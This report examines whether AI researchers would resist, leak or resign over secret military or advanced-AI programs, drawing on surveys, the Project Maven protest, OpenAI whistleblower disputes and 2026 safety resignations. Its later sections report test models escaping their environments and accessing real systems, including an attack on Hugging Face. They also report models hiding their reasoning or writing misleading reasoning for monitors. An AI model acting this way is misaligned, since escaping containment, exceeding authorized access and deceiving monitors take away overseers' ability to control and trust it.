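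Zhang and colleagues checked most thoroughly whether respondents differed from people who had not answered. They looked up public information on 446 non-respondents and found that respondents were more often academics (80% against 68%) and more often doctoral students (33% against 20%), and had fewer influential publications. The shares working in industry were almost equal. Aiken and colleagues found that their respondents resembled the wider group in employer size, location and type of work, but warned that the two groups might still differ in attitude. They also tried leaving national defense out of the invitation and saw no discernible change in the response rate. This is weak evidence that mentioning defense had no effect, because they sent each trial mailing to 300 people and only 3% to 6% replied, so only a very large effect would have shown.

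Most of the people invited to these surveys did not reply, so the results for everyone invited could be very different from those for respondents. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% of respondents said they would resign over autonomous weapons. Among everyone invited, the share would be about 5% if none of the nonrespondents would resign and 88% if all of them would. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, the share of everyone invited with a negative view of Pentagon-funded work could be anywhere between about 1% and 97%. The extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires assumptions about the people who did not reply.

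Comparisons within a survey, such as how workers rank military uses of AI, are more reliable than estimates of the percentage of AI workers who would resign. The same kinds of people answered about weapons and about logistics, so a sample with too many pacifists would raise opposition to both and probably still leave a gap between them. Aiken and colleagues assigned people to groups at random in their experiment, so a skewed sample would affect each group similarly.

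Even the lowest figure matters for a secret program, because one informant may be enough to expose it. If 5% of AI researchers felt strongly enough about a project to threaten resignation, a random team of 300 would include about 15 of them. But no government would pick its team at random. Aiken and colleagues found that people whose employers had done Pentagon-funded research were more positive about it, especially if they had worked on it themselves. Contact with the work may have changed their minds, or people who disliked it may have gone elsewhere. The survey offers some evidence for the second explanation, since concerns about working with the Pentagon, when they had affected respondents' past decisions, had most often affected their choice of employer or project.

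### Old answers and missing questions

The three surveys of working researchers and engineers are dated, because everyone in them answered before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and before companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic became large employers with Pentagon contracts. Zhang and colleagues warned at the time that their survey captured opinion at one moment, soon after Google's staff had forced the company out of Project Maven. Of their respondents, 59% supported Google's decision to leave and 9% opposed it. For most people in 2019, military AI work at their own organization was hypothetical.

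Comparable polls of AI workers from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and recent surveys have mostly covered other groups. ITIF surveyed the public, and IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of retired generals, former officials and others who shape policy. Students are the closest recent substitute, but those surveyed by Abdalla and colleagues were mostly Canadians with no experience at a frontier lab.

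Opinion may have shifted in either direction since 2021. Engineers who disliked the industry's turn toward defense may have left, which would make the remaining workforce more accepting. Those who stayed may also have grown more worried as the systems became more powerful. None of the four surveys can settle this, and the older ones should not be used to represent the views of current staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

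The difference in subject is a bigger problem than the surveys' age. The strongest objections in these surveys are to weapons, while a covert attempt to build superintelligence might look to its staff like ordinary research. Most of the people Aiken and colleagues surveyed would be more willing to take Pentagon money if it funded only basic research, meaning research without an immediate application. Widder (2024) examined the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023 in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* and argues that the "basic research" label "offers shelter from significant moral questions" by hiding the link between a researcher's work and its military use. A government could use the label to make scientists more willing to take part.

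Workers may also lack the information they need to object. Only 17% of respondents to Aiken and colleagues' survey always knew who was funding their projects, and fewer than a third knew more than half the time. These respondents worked at ordinary companies where no one was trying to deceive them. In a secret program, managers would deliberately tell each person only what their task required, so more of the staff might never learn that they were doing work they would want to refuse.

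Respondents hardly mentioned fear of AI itself in their answers about defense work, though it is the motive that matters most to people who expect a secret program to leak. Zhang and colleagues found that 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, but they defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, so a researcher could agree without fearing superintelligence. Nobody asked those who did fear it whether they would refuse to build such a system, or what they would do if their government built it.

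Two other findings suggest how such people might behave in a closed program. Of the conference authors Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, though only 22% said the same of the trained model. Secrecy would go against the habits of many scientists, who might resent it or talk too freely. Among the students, 30% were concerned about military use of their labor, but only 17% thought their field shared that concern. They underestimated how many people agreed with them even though they talk with classmates every day. A cleared worker, who cannot freely ask others for their views, could make the same mistake more easily, and this could be an obstacle to protest.

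No published result from the four surveys measures how many people would expose a secret program. The closest item is an option to speak out anonymously against the employer's decision, which both Zhang and colleagues and Aiken and colleagues offered. But people can dissent this way without disclosing secrets, and in neither survey was the decision itself illegal or the work classified.

A better survey could use the experimental method of Aiken and colleagues. Researchers would describe a classified project to several randomly assigned groups, changing one detail at a time: whether the project broke a treaty, whether a rival was also cheating, and whether the report would go to an inspector general or to a foreign inspector. The differences between the groups would show which details mattered, even if the totals were unreliable. People already doing classified work would be the hardest to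 include, because they have good reason not to tell a stranger by email that they might break the law.

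## The Project Maven protests at Google in 2018

In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to the company's military contract, Project Maven. About a dozen resigned, and Google gave up the contract. A year later, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers what they would do if their employer took on military work.

### What Google agreed to build

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, set up a team to bring commercial AI into military intelligence. The team had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and its project was the Pentagon's first attempt to use state-of-the-art deep learning in a combat zone. American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's software was meant to mark 38 kinds of objects in the footage, such as vehicles, so analysts could focus on what mattered.

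The program itself was public. Its chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, described it at a technology conference in July 2017. The US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reports that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and that he said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

The public did not know that Google was a supplier. Google won the work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia staffing company that held the contract. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes emails in which Google's defense sales team discussed the terms. Neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Aileen Black, a member of the team, expected $15 million for Google over 18 months. She also mentioned a budget of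 $250 million a year, which The Intercept took to be Google's expected revenue, though she may have meant the Pentagon's spending on the whole program.

The team worried that people would find out about the contract. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist of Google's cloud division, called the subject "red meat to the media". Black wanted to announce the contract because Google's part in it "will eventually get out", but Google did not announce it.

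### How the contract became known

Employees whose teams would have to work on Maven were the first to hear of it. Laura Nolan, an engineer who led a team in charge of some of Google's cloud infrastructure, told the Internet Health Report (2022) that she learned of it in late 2017, when a colleague said in a one-to-one meeting that a very big project was coming and her team would have to be involved. The job was to build air-gapped data centers, which have no physical connection to other networks.

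Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air-gap feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), one source said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, postponed the feature after hearing their objections, while another source said only that the engineers got it scaled back. Colleagues admired the engineers and called them the "Group of Nine".

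Most staff outside the cloud division did not hear about Maven until February 2018, five months after Google signed the contract. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to a *New York Times Magazine* extract republished by the AI Now Institute. The news spread on an internal mailing list in late February, and Conger and Cameron broke the story on the technology site Gizmodo on March 6, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Their sources asked for anonymity because they did not have permission to speak. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) followed the same day, reporting ECS Federal's role.

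An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept shows that the general in charge of Maven met 50 members of the project team at a Google site in October 2017. Dozens of people therefore knew about the contract for more than four months before the press reported it. The story came out within days of many employees outside the project learning about the work. In this case, at least, limiting knowledge to the people who needed it kept the secret for a while, even without security clearances or the threat of prison.

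Reporters did not name their sources, who disclosed Google's role as a subcontractor, the sales emails, the timeline, and accounts of staff meetings. This was company information, and none of it appears to have been classified. Google said its software worked on unclassified data, and Conger and Cameron noted that it had no cloud product for secret information. Black also expected that outsiders could learn about the contracting process through a Freedom of Information request. The Center for Public Integrity calls Maven "partly classified", so the program had state secrets, but nothing in the press reports suggests that Google's staff revealed any. The leakers probably did not risk prison, though they did risk their jobs and perhaps a lawsuit.

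### The letter, the resignations and the decision

Employees wrote a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asking him to pull out of Maven and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported on April 4 that more than 3,100 employees had signed, including dozens of senior engineers. A Google spokesman said that most had signed before the company could explain the project, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Hearing Google's side did not end the protest, as roughly 900 more employees signed over the next two months.

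In mid-May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. Many had written accounts of their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. Some objected to using AI in drone warfare, and several said executives no longer listened to staff. Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its record on diversity also contributed to some of the resignations.

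Press counts of signatures differ mostly because reporters made them at different times. Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 in mid-May, and Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported more than 4,000 in early June. The highest count, nearly 5,000, comes from the magazine *Jacobin*, in a passage circulated by Nexa (2018), an Italian mailing list. The passage gives no source for the number.

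The resignation counts are harder to reconcile. *Fortune* reported at least a dozen, and The Intercept (2018) nearly a dozen. *Jacobin* wrote that dozens had resigned, as did Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). But Engadget was summarizing a report by Gizmodo, which had counted about a dozen two weeks earlier. About a dozen is the better-supported number, although it could exclude people who left without giving a reason.

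Google's parent company, Alphabet (2018), had 85,050 employees on March 31, 2018. That total includes Alphabet's smaller businesses, so the true shares of Google's own staff were slightly higher than these:

| Act | Number of people | Share of Alphabet's employees |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by early April | 3,100 | 3.6% |
| Signed by early June | 4,000 | 4.7% |
| Signed, highest count | 5,000 | 5.9% |
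| Resigned, best-supported count | 12 | 0.014%, or 1 in 7,000 |
| Resigned, if "dozens" meant 36 | 36 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,400 |

More than 700 academics signed a separate letter asking Google to end the contract and Alphabet to promise not to develop military technology or use personal data for military purposes. In *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, Gray (2018) quotes their warning about an alliance between companies that hold data on people all over the world and "one country’s military". Few of Google's own staff are on record as making this objection to serving any single state.

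On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud division, told her staff that there would be no follow-on contract. Google would finish the existing work, which ran until March 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018).

The leaks had also damaged Greene's credibility. She had told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, and the day before her announcement The Intercept published the emails that put it at $15 million. A week later she admitted her mistake in an internal message and wrote that she had not corrected it earlier because "in the current climate of leaks" the correction would have leaked too.

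### How far actions fell short of intentions

Zhang and colleagues found that 31% of researchers would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons, more than 2,000 times the share of Alphabet's employees who resigned over Maven. Most of this difference arises because the 31% covers only researchers and includes threats and hypothetical resignations, while the Maven figure is the share of all Alphabet employees who actually resigned.

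Maven's software marked objects in video for a person to review, so it was not an autonomous weapon. It was closer to the surveillance software in the survey, which only 20% of respondents strongly opposed, so far fewer would probably have threatened to resign over Maven than over autonomous weapons.

Employees who threaten to resign also don't have to follow through if the threat works. After the Snowden leaks of 2013, several Google engineers confronted Hölzle over claims that the company had helped with government surveillance and said they might quit. A former executive who was there told Bloomberg that Hölzle voiced his support for them. A survey would have counted these engineers among those who "resign or threaten to resign", whether or not any of them left. Google gave way over Maven less than three months after the story broke, so employees who might have left later in the year never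 had to decide.

The two groups also differed. Alphabet's 85,050 employees included salespeople, lawyers and many others who would never work on a military project. The conference authors surveyed could probably have found new jobs more easily than most Alphabet employees.

The gap remains large after generous allowances for all this. Suppose that only half of Alphabet's employees did technical work, that 36 people resigned, all of them technical, and that only one in ten of the survey's 31% would have left. The predicted resignation rate would then be about 3%, still more than 30 times the actual rate, which would be less than 0.1%.

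A fairer test would count only the people asked to work on Maven, but nobody has published how many there were. Some of the strongest objectors were close to the work. The Group of Nine refused a task, and Laura Nolan, whose team was to take part, resigned. If 500 people had been asked and all 12 who resigned were among them, the rate would be 2.4%, close to the reduced forecast. The one-in-7,000 figure may therefore be a poor guide to how a secret program's staff would behave, because everyone inside would be taking part.

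A quarter of the survey's respondents said they would speak out publicly, but very few Google employees did so under their own names in 2018. One was Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who had left in April and told Bloomberg that management seemed surprised by the reaction. Most of those quoted spoke anonymously, and several had already decided to leave.

### Why Google gave way

Google's culture made the protest easy to organize. *Three Years of Misery Inside Google* (Tiku, 2019) describes thousands of internal mailing lists, one with more than 30,000 members, and a weekly meeting where employees challenged executives. The company told employees they were "obligated to dissent" when they disagreed with something. In return for this openness, employees kept the company's business confidential. Many seem to have felt that executives broke this agreement first by hiding Maven from them.

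Google also needed its engineers more than it needed the contract. Boing Boing's *Deep look at the Googler Uprising, drawing on insider interviews* (2019), which summarizes Tiku's article, calls the motto "Don't Be Evil" a key advantage in recruiting when engineers were exceptionally scarce. The letter's signers used this as leverage, warning that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent" (quoted in ZNetwork, 2018). Alphabet took in $31.1 billion in the first quarter of 2018, about 2,000 times what Google expected from Maven over 18 months.

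Maven could have led to much larger deals, however. Google was also pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and continued to do so after the June announcement before dropping out that October. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, Google said that it lacked the necessary clearances and could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI principles. The Group of Nine may have contributed to the withdrawal, since Bloomberg had reported that without an air gap Google could struggle to win parts of JEDI. But the air gap was not hard to build, and Google could have given the job to someone else.

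Google could leave without stopping the program. More than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The Pentagon was still shaken. A memo sent to about 50 defense officials in late June read, "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative."

A secret government program would share only one of these conditions, the need for scarce talent. Joshua Marcuse, who ran the Pentagon's advisory board on innovation, said of outside experts that "they have to choose to work with us". His colleague Chris Lynch expected the military to go ahead with less capable people if it had to. Such people may be good enough to build software that recognizes trucks, but a government racing to build superintelligence might fail without the best researchers, so those who refused to join could slow it down considerably.

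A secret state program would lack the other conditions of the Maven protest. Managers would not give staff a mailing list to discuss the project. A government willing to break a treaty for a program would consider it vital, whereas Maven was a tiny part of Google's business. Google could also end its involvement by letting a contract lapse, but staff inside a state program would be petitioning the same government that had decided to cheat, with little chance of success. Objectors could refuse the work, leave, or tell an outsider, and the Maven leaks are more relevant to that last choice than the petition's 4,000 signatures are.

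### What happened to the victory

Google published its AI principles on June 7, 2018. It promised not to build weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance technology that violated international norms. It did not rule out other sales to armed forces. It is debatable whether these rules would have excluded Maven, because Google had always described the software as a way to flag images for human review.

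The protest changed who supplied the technology, but the armed forces kept using AI on drone footage. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved this. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over Maven, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, and the Pentagon has since made it a core military system.

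Relations inside Google worsened. In November 2018 about 20,000 employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, roughly five times as many as had signed the Maven letter. Fortune (2019) reported that two of the organizers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, later accused Google of retaliating against them. Both left in June 2019. According to Stapleton's account in PPC Land, Google dismissed five other employees around that November. It settled after the National Labor Relations Board took up their case.

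The company also became quicker to punish protest over military customers. Under Project Nimbus, a contract announced in 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. Workers who opposed the contract compared their campaign to the one against Maven, and one told Gizmodo that colleagues had received warnings just for showing empathy for Palestinians. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google dismissed 28 people within days and more soon afterward, about 50 in all by the organizers' count, or roughly four times the number who had resigned over Maven. Google's responses to the two campaigns are not directly comparable, because a sit-in is more disruptive than a petition, but after 2024 employees had good reason to think they could be fired for protesting openly.

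In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited global competition for AI leadership in a blog post he co-wrote. The promises had lasted less than seven years. Google had already won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2022.

Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that staff had far less influence over such decisions by 2026. That spring, close to 600 employees signed a letter against Google's classified Pentagon contract. The number later reached about 1,000, but the company went ahead. Layoffs had made workers easier to replace, and managers hoped that AI might replace some of them. Laura Nolan, the engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had learned from that episode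 and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Rivals had accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was not alone.

The outcome supports this argument, but the signature counts are weaker evidence than they look. A Google DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that some colleagues had never heard of the letter, because nobody at the company discussed the deal in internal announcements. Fewer people may have signed because fewer knew about the letter, because they were afraid, or because they had come to accept military work. The totals do not distinguish between these explanations, which would have different implications for a secret program.

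Staff who can no longer stop a contract may still be able to reveal it. The press reported the 2026 deal before Google had told its employees about it, so someone in the company or the government had leaked it, even though the mailing lists were gone.

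## Safety resignations and the right to warn letter

The Google employees who leaked the Maven emails objected to what one customer might do with AI. Workers who fear that the technology itself could kill everyone have a stronger reason to leak. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many such people, and they are unlikely to go to prison for talking to a reporter. If fear of AI leads anyone to leak secrets, it should have led people at these two companies to do so.

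### What criticism could cost at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who led its "superalignment" team, left in May 2024, the day after the company released GPT-4o. The team looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. *OpenAI: Exodus*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Leike said on Twitter that OpenAI had grown increasingly hostile to safety work and had deprived his team of resources. Several colleagues had already left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, and William Saunders, who had spent three years on the technical staff. After Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI closed the superalignment team.

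Departing OpenAI employees faced an unusual obstacle to speaking about any of this. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, called units, which vested (became the employee's own) over time. TechRepublic (2024) noted that this equity could be worth far more than a salary. OpenAI told departing staff that they might have to sign a general release to keep their vested units. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past disputes, but OpenAI's also included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. An employee who wanted to warn the public could therefore lose pay she had already earned.

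Former employees and their friends later noticed that the company's rules required a release, but that a release did not have to mention criticism. In principle, an employee could have hired a lawyer to write one without the promise not to criticize the company, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would have accepted it.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He has said that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, which makes him the clearest example of an AI worker willing to take a heavy financial loss for the freedom to speak. He did not lose it in the end. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on May 18 that he was "embarrassed" by the equity clause and invited worried former employees to contact him. OpenAI then told former staff in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" any vested units,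 and that it would not enforce the promises not to criticize it. If the memo was accurate, no one had ever lost vested equity under the clause, and it had affected people only through the threat of that loss.

Employees can also threaten to resign. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of the staff threatened to quit unless he came back. It was the largest resignation threat in the industry's history, and it helped to restore him within days. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) links the staff's support for him to equity that could be worth millions if the company behaved like an ordinary startup. Several members of the safety team later accused Altman of moving too fast.

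### What the letter asked for

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former AI lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

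The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and dangers of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Staff could fill the gap, but their confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they focus on illegal acts and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

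1. The company will not forbid criticism over risk, or punish it by holding back money that an employee has already earned.
2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organization that has the right expertise.
3. The company will support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
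4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle, which goes furthest, is that a worker should first raise her concerns through an adequate anonymous process if one exists, and otherwise "should retain" her freedom to take them to the public. In either case, she should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. The signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and a worker and her employer would probably disagree about both.

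The third principle includes an allowance for trade secrets that the fourth omits. Suppose an engineer learns from internal tests that a new model can help people make a dangerous virus, and the company plans to release it anyway. Under the third principle, she could tell a newspaper that the model is unsafe. The newspaper would ask for evidence, but the test results are confidential. The fourth principle would protect her if she published them after the board ignored her. She would not need to publish the training method that gave the model this ability, and doing so could make the danger worse.

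An engineer who exposed a secret national program would also mainly be revealing that something happened, rather than how it was done. Inspectors would need to know that a training run took place at a certain site, but they would not need the algorithm. In that respect, the signatories were asking for the right kind of freedom. But they assumed that workers could safely go to regulators, which staff in a secret program could not count on.

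### How the companies responded

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also set up a hotline for employees to voice concerns anonymously, and later in 2024 it published its internal policy on raising concerns. None of the letter's signatories was listed as a current Anthropic employee. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not use them against people who raised safety concerns.

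These steps largely meet the first principle and partly meet the second. A company's own hotline does not give employees an anonymous way to reach an outside body. Neither company promised to tolerate employees publishing confidential information after internal complaints had failed. Juliette Powell, a New York University professor who studies employee protests, told TechRepublic that open letters from employees "don't amount to much" without public support. She thought large companies were very unlikely to agree to such terms and enforce them.

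Platformer instead criticized the signatories for offering few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first and later admitted part of it. Platformer suggested that the charges might seem thin because contracts prevented employees from saying more.

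That explanation can be partly tested, because OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism a few weeks earlier. If fear of losing equity had been the main obstacle, former staff should then have given many more details. They criticized OpenAI more freely, but only a few added new facts. The test is incomplete because former employees still had a separate duty to protect confidential information and could be sued for breaking it.

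### What people revealed after the letter

Saunders gave the most specific account that September. In his *Written Testimony* (Saunders, 2024) to a US Senate subcommittee, he said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He revealed this problem, which the company would probably not have disclosed itself, without describing the technical weaknesses. Senators could therefore use the testimony to ask the company hard questions, while a thief would have learned little from it. He told the senators that insiders would need a clear point of contact and legal protection if Congress wanted to hear more from them.

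Others mostly offered judgments. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on preparing for highly capable AI, left to work independently and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. Fortune's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) described his departure as one in a series. A run of exits by safety staff is suggestive, but people in other jobs also leave AI companies often, so the number of exits means little without a comparison to other staff.

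Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in April 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's plan to become a more conventional business. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, declared that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic staff. The charter commits the company to safety research and to avoiding a dangerous race. Markov's declaration was evidence about how managers behaved, not about what any model could do.

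In another resignation, the researcher Tom Cunningham left OpenAI over economic research, accusing the company of holding back unwelcome findings about AI's effects on the economy, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied suppressing research. After Cunningham left, its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff on the company's internal messaging system that OpenAI had to take responsibility for outcomes because it was not just a research institution. *Wired* obtained that message too, so someone was still passing on internal material.

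*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. The departures received some press coverage, but far less than the attention that followed in September.

### The wave of September 2026

The danger had become less hypothetical by that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models they were testing had broken out of their test environments and accessed real computer systems without permission. One attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, 100 times the number who had signed the 2024 letter, signed a letter calling for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. If most were technical staff, they would make up about a quarter of the 5,000 such staff that Scher and colleagues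 estimated in 2025, though the companies have grown since. They were asking for a policy their employers could support, which carried less risk than asking for the freedom to reveal secrets.

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that could improve itself. As Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he said OpenAI's staff had not grasped how high the stakes were. Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he said, but raced ahead because they trusted themselves more than they trusted their rivals.

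Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who heads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". None of the OpenAI employees who signed the right to warn letter in 2024 had been willing to be named, though its statements were much milder.

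Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the resignation was unremarkable in itself, since researchers had been leaving with similar warnings for years, but that the Hugging Face attack and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had made the public more receptive. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that within days the heads of frontier labs were also calling for a slowdown, which drew still more attention to the subject.

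Coxon did this without revealing any technical secrets. He described his colleagues' private beliefs, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed parts of his account. He had little reason to take the legal risk of publishing documents when a general warning could reach 100 million people. The success of general warnings may therefore have reduced disclosure at the companies. A general warning would be less useful to someone in a secret program, because inspectors cannot search a site based only on a warning that AI is dangerous.

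By September 19, HuffPost Greece's *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) listed ten scientists, including Coxon, who had resigned and warned about AI. Even if all ten had come from those 5,000 technical staff, they would make up only 0.2% of the group. More resignations followed. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, announced his in *The Atlantic* in early October. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" and that advanced AI needed safeguards closer to those of nuclear power or aviation. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and strengthening their guardrails when problems appeared. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*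 (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

### Dismissals for alleged leaks

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. According to Aschenbrenner, whose account Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such drafts was normal at the company. He believes he was fired partly because of his memo to the board about OpenAI's weak security against foreign spies. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

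Aschenbrenner did not expose wrongdoing to the public in either account. If he is right, he followed a common research practice and OpenAI used it as a pretext to fire him, but if OpenAI is right, he ignored rules he knew about. His main worry was theft by a foreign power, so the episode is weak evidence that fear of AI itself makes people disclose confidential information.

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. It later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said in a statement to CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

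All three worked on safety, and at least two had recently expressed alarm in public. In September Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and Wang had written about the danger of speeding toward AI that improves itself. Korbak had also said that he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, during METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. But no outlet had reported that METR received the information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI had not said what the information was or who received it.

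The three denied the charge in an October 8 open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also wrote that the company's statements about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that were a normal part of the job a week earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI defended the firings in an internal memo, covered in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), and in a public statement. The company called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

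Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". Whether it was depends on facts that neither side has published. If the researchers gave an outside body evidence of a danger that managers were ignoring, they came close to what the fourth principle of the 2024 letter was meant to protect, although its wording covers only sharing information with the public. If they were careless with files while cooperating on an approved inquiry, their case has little bearing on whether frightened workers disclose secrets. If their denial is fully accurate, there was no disclosure.

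### Anonymous accounts of unreleased models

Anonymous sources have revealed more to reporters than most of the people who resigned. Two days before the dismissals became public, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside employees' warnings. On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described the companies' most powerful models. They said many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely.

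The sources said these models were far more powerful than anything the companies had released and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Companies used to monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it wrote before answering. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking it. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

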